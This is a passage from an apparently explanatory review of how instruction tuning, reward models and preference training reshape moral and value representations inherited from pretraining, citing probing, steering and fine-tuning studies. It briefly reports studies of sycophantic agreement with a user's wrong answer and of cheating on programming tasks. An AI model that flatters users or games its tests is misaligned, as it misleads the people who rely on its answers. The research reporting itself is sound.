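| Average rise in log-odds of "Yes" with sympathetic framing | 0.04 | 12.18 |
| Share of events where "Yes" became more probable | 51% | 83% |
| Cosine between framing and judgment directions, layer 25 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

A rise of 12.18 in the log-odds of "Yes" against "No" multiplies the odds by about 195,000 (e^12.18), while a rise of 0.04 increases them by only 4%. The two versions could be distinguished almost as well from the base model's hidden states as from the tuned model's, but the base model's answers did not consistently depend on which version it received.

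The two directions were 8.4 times more aligned in the tuned model, but this ratio is less precise than it looks because the base model's cosine is so close to zero. Comparing each model's highest cosine in any layer gives a ratio of 6. In the tuned model, the framing direction had cosines of up to about 0.05 with unrelated word pairs such as "cat" and "dog", so the base model's 0.04 is effectively no alignment. The tuned model's 0.31 corresponds to an angle of about 72 degrees, so most of the framing direction has no direct effect on the answer at that layer.

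Konrad and colleagues also intervened on the tuned model's activations to test whether it uses the framing, since alignment alone would not prove this. Replacing the outputs of ten attention heads with averages reduced the shift from 12.18 to 5.04, while doing the same to random sets of ten heads had almost no effect. Copying the hidden state at layer 20 from the condemning version into the sympathetic one reproduced 89% of the difference in the answer, and copying in the other direction reproduced 52%. Replacing the moral stories with pleasant and unpleasant descriptions of food or weather removed nearly all the alignment at layer 25, so the alignment there was not a response to pleasant language in general.

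Using the information did not necessarily improve the model's judgments, since the events were the same in both versions. A model that changes its verdict because a killer tells the story may be easier to manipulate. The tuned model did resist this influence in some cases. Sympathetic framing lowered the preference for "Yes" in 17 of the 100 events, and in 15 of those 17 the sympathetic version was a wrongdoer's own account.

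### How far the result supports redirection

The finding that the base model ignores framing is based on its answers to a direct question, which base models often answer badly. Both models got the same prompts, and the base model may not have treated them as questions that needed a verdict. PaLM and GPT-3 also did poorly on direct questions but much better when given a few worked examples. If examples made the Gemma base model's answers depend on framing, then it would fail to use the information only under some prompts, and tuning would mainly have removed the need for examples.

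In the tuned model, the framing direction's cosines with other word pairs fit this interpretation. The direction aligned most with "Yes" and "No", at 0.31. The highest cosine was 0.09 for "right" and "wrong" and 0.07 for "justified" and "unjustified". Tuning therefore seems to have connected the framing more strongly to a format for answering questions than to moral vocabulary.

It is also unclear what the base model represents. A probe could identify the framing with at least 85% accuracy in every layer, including the earliest, which suggests that individual words reveal much of it, but the study doesn't compare the probe with a bag-of-words classifier. The finding that framing affects verdicts holds in all ten tuned models the study compares, but the contrast with a base model comes from a single pair.

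Laubrock's experiments outside morality make the general pattern more credible. The base models that had misjudged negated statements improved after tuning. On another task, judging whether a person or an AI wrote a German text, tuning made the answers less accurate on average. He also added 2,000 correctly labeled judgments of news texts to a model's fine-tuning data. Its answers improved for newspaper and textbook passages but became systematically wrong for chat messages, while the results of probes on the texts themselves changed little. A small amount of training can thus change how a model uses information it already has, making its answers better or worse. The model's answers and its representations are not always so separate, though. In one of four models, the representation of the negated statements also contributed strongly to the improvement.

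*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that the base version of Llama 3.1 8B already has a mechanism for agreeing with a stated wrong answer. In the tuned model, the ten early attention heads with the largest effects were more than twice as strong as in the base model. Picking the strongest heads after tuning exaggerates the increase, and the trend across the early heads was an increase closer to a third. The heads that retrieve the correct answer hardly changed. Here too, tuning seems to have selectively strengthened existing components rather than created new ones.

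### Fine-tuning on stories, moral rules and Darwin

Fine-tuning can also change how robustly a model represents a distinction without changing how well a probe detects it. Reblitz-Richardson tested this with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. He fine-tuned the step-1,000 checkpoint of OLMo-2 1B separately on three sets of texts: stories by Aesop, the Grimms and Andersen; repeated declarative statements such as "Stealing is wrong"; and writing by Darwin as a non-moral control. He measured probe accuracy on the pairs with morally loaded words, and critical noise, the level of random noise at which a probe fails.

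| Training text | Tokens | Best probe accuracy | Average critical noise | Fragile layers (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 247,000 | 0.74 | 7.38 | 6 |
| Moral statements | 500,000 | 0.75 | 5.63 | 10 |
| Darwin | 420,000 | 0.75 | 6.94 | 7 |

Accuracy was nearly the same for all three models, but the one trained on moral statements was the most fragile. It had learned to predict those statements very well, with its loss falling from 5.5 to 1.0, while the loss on the stories fell only from 4.3 to 4.0. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the model memorized the sentence templates and that its moral distinctions came to depend on narrow patterns that noise easily disrupts.

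The difference is smaller than the table suggests. The values in the hidden states of the model trained on moral statements were about 10% smaller on average, so the same noise disturbed them more. In a later analysis, Reblitz-Richardson corrected for this and calculated critical noise without the coarse list of noise levels. The model trained on statements scored 1.37, compared with 1.75 and 1.87 for the other two. Its estimated difference from the model trained on stories was 0.44 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.91), so the order barely holds.

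Repetition may explain this result better than moral content does. The stories and Darwin produced similar fragility, although only the stories were chosen for their morals. Fine-tuning on repeated non-moral statements, such as "Copper is a metal", would show whether templates have the same effect regardless of subject. None of the three collections made loaded words easier to detect, since the best layer of the starting checkpoint had already reached about 0.80.

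This experiment is only indirect evidence about assistants. It continued next-token training on a very early checkpoint, whereas instruction tuning starts from a finished base model and trains it on requests paired with answers. The experiment does show that equal probe accuracy before and after tuning would not establish that a moral representation is unchanged.

### Why verdicts can change when directions survive

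A model's moral verdict depends on both what its representations contain and how it combines them. Suppose an employee disobeys a manager's order to hide a safety fault. A model might represent the act as +2 for protecting people and −2 for respecting authority, both before and after tuning. If its verdict is a weighted sum of these scores, tuning can reverse the verdict by changing only the weights.

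| | Weight on protecting people | Weight on respecting authority | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Tuned model | 0.7 | 0.3 | +0.8 |

Probes for both concerns would give identical results in the two models, even though one condemns the employee and the other approves. Tuning could also leave the weights alone and change the score at which an act counts as acceptable. That would change verdicts on borderline acts such as gambling while leaving murder condemned. The norms on which countries and eras differ are therefore probably the ones that tuning can most easily change.

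Instruction tuning shifts models' verdicts, but not always in the same direction. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared base and tuned models on the trade-off between following cultural norms and allowing personal preferences. Tuning moved Llama furthest towards allowing preferences and Qwen slightly in the same direction, while DeepSeek and Mistral moved towards following norms. These shifts do not match the changes in separation and steering that Yu and colleagues found, which were similar in Llama and Mistral but opposite in Qwen. The studies measured different things, so the mismatch is only suggestive, but it is a reason not to infer a change in verdicts from a change in how strongly a model encodes moral concerns.

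The training recipe also affects whether a model acts on its moral judgments, as the comparison of Meta's assistant with Tulu 3 showed. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson found that the gap between judgment and action was already present after the first tuning stage, in which the model learns from example answers. The next stage, which trains the model to prefer the better of two answers, did not widen the gap.

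The evidence favors the view that instruction tuning redirects existing moral representations, since base models already separate moral concerns and tuning mostly changes how strongly these distinctions affect answers. It does not show that base models' moral verdicts stay the same after tuning. A direct test would ask a base model and its tuned version the same contested questions, give the base model enough examples to answer properly, and compare the verdicts item by item. The examples would have to be about non-moral topics, because moral examples could introduce the norms being tested.

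## What preference training inherits from pretraining

Preference training is the stage where developers most directly try to replace what a model picked up from text with what people want from it. In RLHF, the scores that guide this stage come from a reward model, which developers build from a pretrained language model. A leaning that the reward model inherits from pretraining could therefore affect the scores meant to correct such leanings.

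### How pretraining can enter the reward

A language model's last component turns a hidden state into probabilities for the next word. To make a reward model, a developer typically swaps this component for one that outputs a single number, the score r of an answer, then trains the model on pairs of answers that people have compared. Comparisons are useful because, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, annotators don't have to write perfect answers themselves. Training adjusts the weights so that the scores predict the annotators' choices:

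P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

An answer that scores one point higher than its rival should win 73% of the time.

The comparisons directly constrain only some of the reward model's scores. Even if no comparison pairs an answer about freedom with one about love, the reward model will still score one above the other. Their order will depend on what the language model had already learned about the two words and on what the reward model happens to learn from the other comparisons.

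The reward model then guides the training of the assistant. In theory, that training ends with these probabilities:

P_tuned(answer) = P_start(answer) × exp(β × r(answer)) / Z

P_start is the probability before preference training, β sets how strongly reward changes the probabilities, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Pretraining can affect both P_start and the reward r. As an invented example, suppose a model answers "freedom" 60% of the time and "love" 40% of the time, and β is 1. If the reward model scores the two answers equally, the shares stay the same. If it scores "freedom" one point higher, the share of "freedom" rises to 80%, and if it scores "love" one point higher, the share of "freedom" falls to 36%.

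### One-word answers from ten reward models

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examines ten open reward models that ranked highly on a public leaderboard, four built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3, for such biases. In earlier work, members of the group had scored every token in a reward model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and a Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference comparisons.

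To measure this more systematically, the researchers used a dictionary of words for agency and communion, which psychologists call the "Big Two". Agency covers the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "ability", "freedom"), and communion covers relationships with others ("love", "family", "friendship"). These are values only in a broad sense. Ranking "freedom" above "love" doesn't involve judging any act right or wrong, so the study is indirect evidence about moral norms.

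The reward models scored the words as answers to 54 prompts, half about the best thing in the world and half about the worst. For the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For the worst thing, both differences reversed, as expected if the scores reflect values and not just a tendency to score certain words highly. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call a medium effect.

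Llama-based models lean towards agency only relative to Gemma-based models. Among their ten highest-scoring tokens, Gemma-based models had on average five communion words and no agency words. Llama-based models had on average 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, so they too favored communion.

Christian and colleagues repeated the test with words for the five moral foundations. When the prompts concerned the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the result for care reversed when the prompts concerned the worst thing. Llama-based models ranked authority words higher for both the best and the worst thing, which would make little sense if they valued authority more. The results for authority, loyalty and sanctity may therefore reflect how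 the models treat the words themselves.

### Tracing the difference to pretrained models

The ten reward models also differ in ways other than model family. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion weights, while no Llama-based one has more than 8 billion. So the researchers also tested a language model from each family, comparing the log-probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 agency and communion nouns after the same prompts. Both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions differed in the same way as the reward models.

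This is the most direct evidence that the difference existed before any tuning, but it comes from one pair of small models. It also cannot show which text caused the difference, because Gemma and Llama differ in architecture and training procedure as well as in data.

A second analysis covered more models. Christian and colleagues treated the difference between two language models as if it were a reward that would turn one into the other. If p is the first model's probability for a token and q the second model's, the token's score is:

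score = ½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

Without the first factor, tokens that both models would almost never produce can dominate the comparison. If p is one in a billion and q is one in a million, the difference in logarithms is 6.9, but the score is only about 0.000003. A token with p = 0.1 and q = 0.5 has a smaller log difference, 1.6, but a score of 0.48.

On the question about the greatest thing ever, the score for going from Gemma to Llama was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love" in all 21 pairings of models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The gap nearly always widened with model size. The models were instruction-tuned, so Google's and Meta's tuning may have contributed to the gap.

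### How much preference data it takes to close the gap

Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models from the two small instruction-tuned models, using identical settings and data. With Skywork, a set of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models was widest at the start. It narrowed over roughly the first 4,000 of 9,578 training steps, then stayed about the same without closing. During training, the two models moved closer together as the Gemma-based one raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and the Llama-based one raised its scores for communion words such as "families".

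The amount of data mattered more than its source. The researchers trained more reward models on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a different collection, and found that it took about 100,000 or more to reduce the difference between Gemma and Llama. That amount did not close the gap for reward models built on Qwen2.5 3B, which favored communion even more strongly than Gemma did. Another developer's Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons. The developer's training method preserves the language model's ability to generate text, and may also preserve its leanings.

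These figures probably depend on the training method. The group used LoRA, and adjusting all the original weights instead might close the gap with fewer comparisons. Every run started from an instruction-tuned model, so the runs measure how long a leaning lasts, whether it came from pretraining or instruction tuning. The group also didn't use these reward models to train an assistant, so how much of the gap would reach users is unknown.

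Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, found similar persistence in assistants' answers. They told a model how a speaker really rated a cake, from one to five stars, and had it pick which of eight replies, such as "not amazing", the speaker would give when asked how the cake tasted. They used these choices to estimate how much weight the model gives to being informative, to being kind and to appearing to have a certain balance of the two. They followed eight training runs, one for each combination of two starting models (Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1), two sets of comparisons and two training algorithms.

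The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. Qwen gave more weight to being informative than Llama did throughout training, and the choice of comparisons shifted both models without making their overall profiles converge. But the balance between informativeness and kindness that speakers try to project did converge when the training algorithm used a reward model. On a scale from 0 (purely kind) to 1 (purely informative), it ended at about 0.7 in all four runs. Murthy and colleagues attribute the lasting differences to the base model and its pretraining data, but they too started from instruction-tuned models, so their experiment cannot separate the effects of Alibaba's and Meta's pretraining from those of the companies' tuning.

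### Values that come from the tuning data

Other experiments show expressed values changing quickly. An early example is *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, a 2024 study of Google's multilingual mT5 model. It reused Arora and colleagues' fill-in-the-blank survey sentences, 237 in each of 13 languages. The study trained the model further on just 2,000 sentences from news articles, Wikipedia, the Bible or the Quran, then checked which answers changed. News and Wikipedia text changed between 7% and 35% of the answers, depending on the languages, and scripture changed between 9% and 43%.

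The content of the new text explains little of this. On average, only 14% of the changes were specific to one training language. Among the news sources, Reuters articles, which the researchers chose as politically neutral, tended to change the most answers. Many of the original answers may have been near-ties that any further training would change. The experiment also continued the model's pretraining task, so it only loosely resembles training an assistant.

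In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the values that models express during the stages of training that turn a base model into an assistant. They used four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 3 to 8 billion weights. At regular intervals, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", and had GPT-4o estimate the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92%.

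Instruction tuning moved the answers toward those in the training examples, and did so early. Training the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised the average probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, and that probability came close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. Training on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. Although neither collection was designed to teach opinions about immigration, the difference matches their contents, since 72.3% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive.

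Bhatia and colleagues then applied preference training on two popular sets of comparisons and reported that it caused little or no further change. Their figures for one set, UltraFeedback, are less clear-cut. The table gives the change in the average probability of a supportive answer. PPO is the usual algorithm for training with a reward model, while DPO and SimPO learn from the comparisons directly.

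| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

Preference training usually changed stances less than WildChat did, but several of its changes were still as large as the 0.15 that the researchers count as an effect of instruction tuning.

The changes are smaller partly because the preferred and rejected answers in these collections mostly differ in style and rarely in stance. To test this, the researchers had a language model write opposing answers to 9,453 prompts and always marked the same side as preferred. DPO then raised support on immigration by 0.53 when support was the preferred side, but moved the model only partway toward opposition when opposition was preferred. SimPO raised support by 0.15. PPO hardly changed it in either direction, probably because it penalizes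 departures from the instruction-tuned model. Weakening that penalty made the stances move more.

These findings are compatible with the lasting gap between reward models. WildChat and Alpaca contain answers on the topics that Bhatia and colleagues asked about, while ordinary comparisons of assistants' answers probably rarely involve whether freedom matters more than love. Later training may overwrite the values its examples address and leave others mostly in place. Neither study tested this directly, and Bhatia and colleagues leave the role of pretraining to future work.

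A later result from a much larger model supports the emphasis on example answers. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an informal research update from 2026, reports on versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash whose only training after pretraining was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or training on example answers. They behaved remarkably like the released models, which had also been through reinforcement learning, on tests of dilemmas about how an AI system should act, refusals of harmful requests, and cheating on programming tasks. The update does not extend the claim to other model families. The result also cannot show how much pretraining contributed, because every model in the comparison had the same pretraining.

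The example answers may not be the whole explanation either. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, by the same Google DeepMind team, reports that removing examples with an unwanted trait from the tuning data often does surprisingly little to remove the trait from the model. If a trait came only from examples that visibly display it, filtering them out should work. The paper considers seven possible reasons why it often doesn't.

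### Undoing a preference with further training

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested how easily a later stage can overwrite a preference whose strength they controlled. They used American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers, and counted how often a model sided with each:

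agreement = answers matching group 1 / (answers matching group 1 + answers matching group 2)

A score of 0.5 means the model favors neither group. The researchers trained 11 copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on example answers that mixed the two groups' opinions in different proportions. The copies' agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. The researchers then trained each copy further, again with different mixtures.

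A second round of example answers overwrote the preference learned from the first. Whatever preference a copy started with, its agreement score crossed 0.5 when between 40% and 60% of the new answers were Democratic. DPO left much more of the old preference in place. An evenly split set of comparisons barely changed the copies, and rebalancing an extreme copy required a clear majority of opinions from the other side.

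The third method, GRPO, is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model answers a question several times and learns from differences in reward among its answers. For some copies, no mixture restored balance when training included GRPO. A model that always picks the Republican answer never produces a Democratic one to reward, which probably explains much of this failure.

The method of a later stage thus matters as much as its content, and the usual order of training, with example answers first and preference training second, favors whatever the example answers taught. The experiment is less informative about what pretraining taught, because the researchers created the initial preferences through fine-tuning. Their main tests also used reworded training questions. On survey questions outside the training data, the models moved in the same direction but less, so the rest of a model's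 opinions may be harder to overwrite.

### Whether tuned models return to pretrained behavior

Later training might also undo tuning without anyone intending it. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that models are "elastic", meaning that they tend to return to what they learned in pretraining when someone trains them further. Their theory compares a model to two springs joined end to end, one for each body of training data. When a disturbance stretches the pair, the stiffer spring stretches less. The amount of data plays the part of stiffness:

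amount of data × change in fit to that data = the same value for both bodies of data

If the pretraining text is 1,000 times as large as the tuning data, a disturbance that worsens the model's fit to the pretraining text by 0.001 worsens its fit to the tuning data by 1. But the derivation assumes that the model learns from all the data together, whereas developers train it on the pretraining text first and the tuning data afterward.

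One experiment tests whether moving back towards the base model is easier than moving away from it. The researchers fine-tuned Llama models in three equal steps and saved a copy after each. They then trained earlier copies on later copies' answers, and later copies on earlier copies' answers. Training towards the base model gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, but the advantage ranged from 0.096 down to 0.0002. A simpler explanation is that a later copy has already trained on everything the earlier one has, but not the other way round, so it may predict the earlier copy's answers more easily even if it has no tendency to return to the base model.

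The other experiment trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behavior and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of bad behavior. "Good" meant positive film reviews in one version and safe answers in the other. The models trained on more good examples started out better but deteriorated faster and ended up worse than those trained on fewer. The initial drop was also steeper in larger Qwen models and in copies of the small model TinyLlama with more pretraining.

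A return to pretrained behavior would explain the fast drop but not why the most thoroughly trained models ended lowest, since it should bring all the models back to the same place. The new examples also taught bad behavior directly, so further training on neutral text would better test whether models drift back on their own. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) accepts the theory but adds that some examples cause much more reversion than others, chiefly those that differ most from the tuned model's predictions. If so, how much a model reverts depends on more than the sizes of the two datasets.

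Liu and colleagues studied political preferences, which are closer to moral verdicts than film reviews or safety are. They tested how easily models with the same final preference change their answers. All the models favored Republican answers after the last stage of training, but one group had already favored them after the first stage, while the other had been neutral. An intervention called "override", which left the weights alone, flipped 2% of answers in the first group and 10% in the second. Another, which changed the weights, flipped 20% in the first group and 36% in the second. An earlier stage can therefore affect how hard a model's values are to change even when its ordinary answers no longer show any difference, and a leaning from pretraining might have the same effect.
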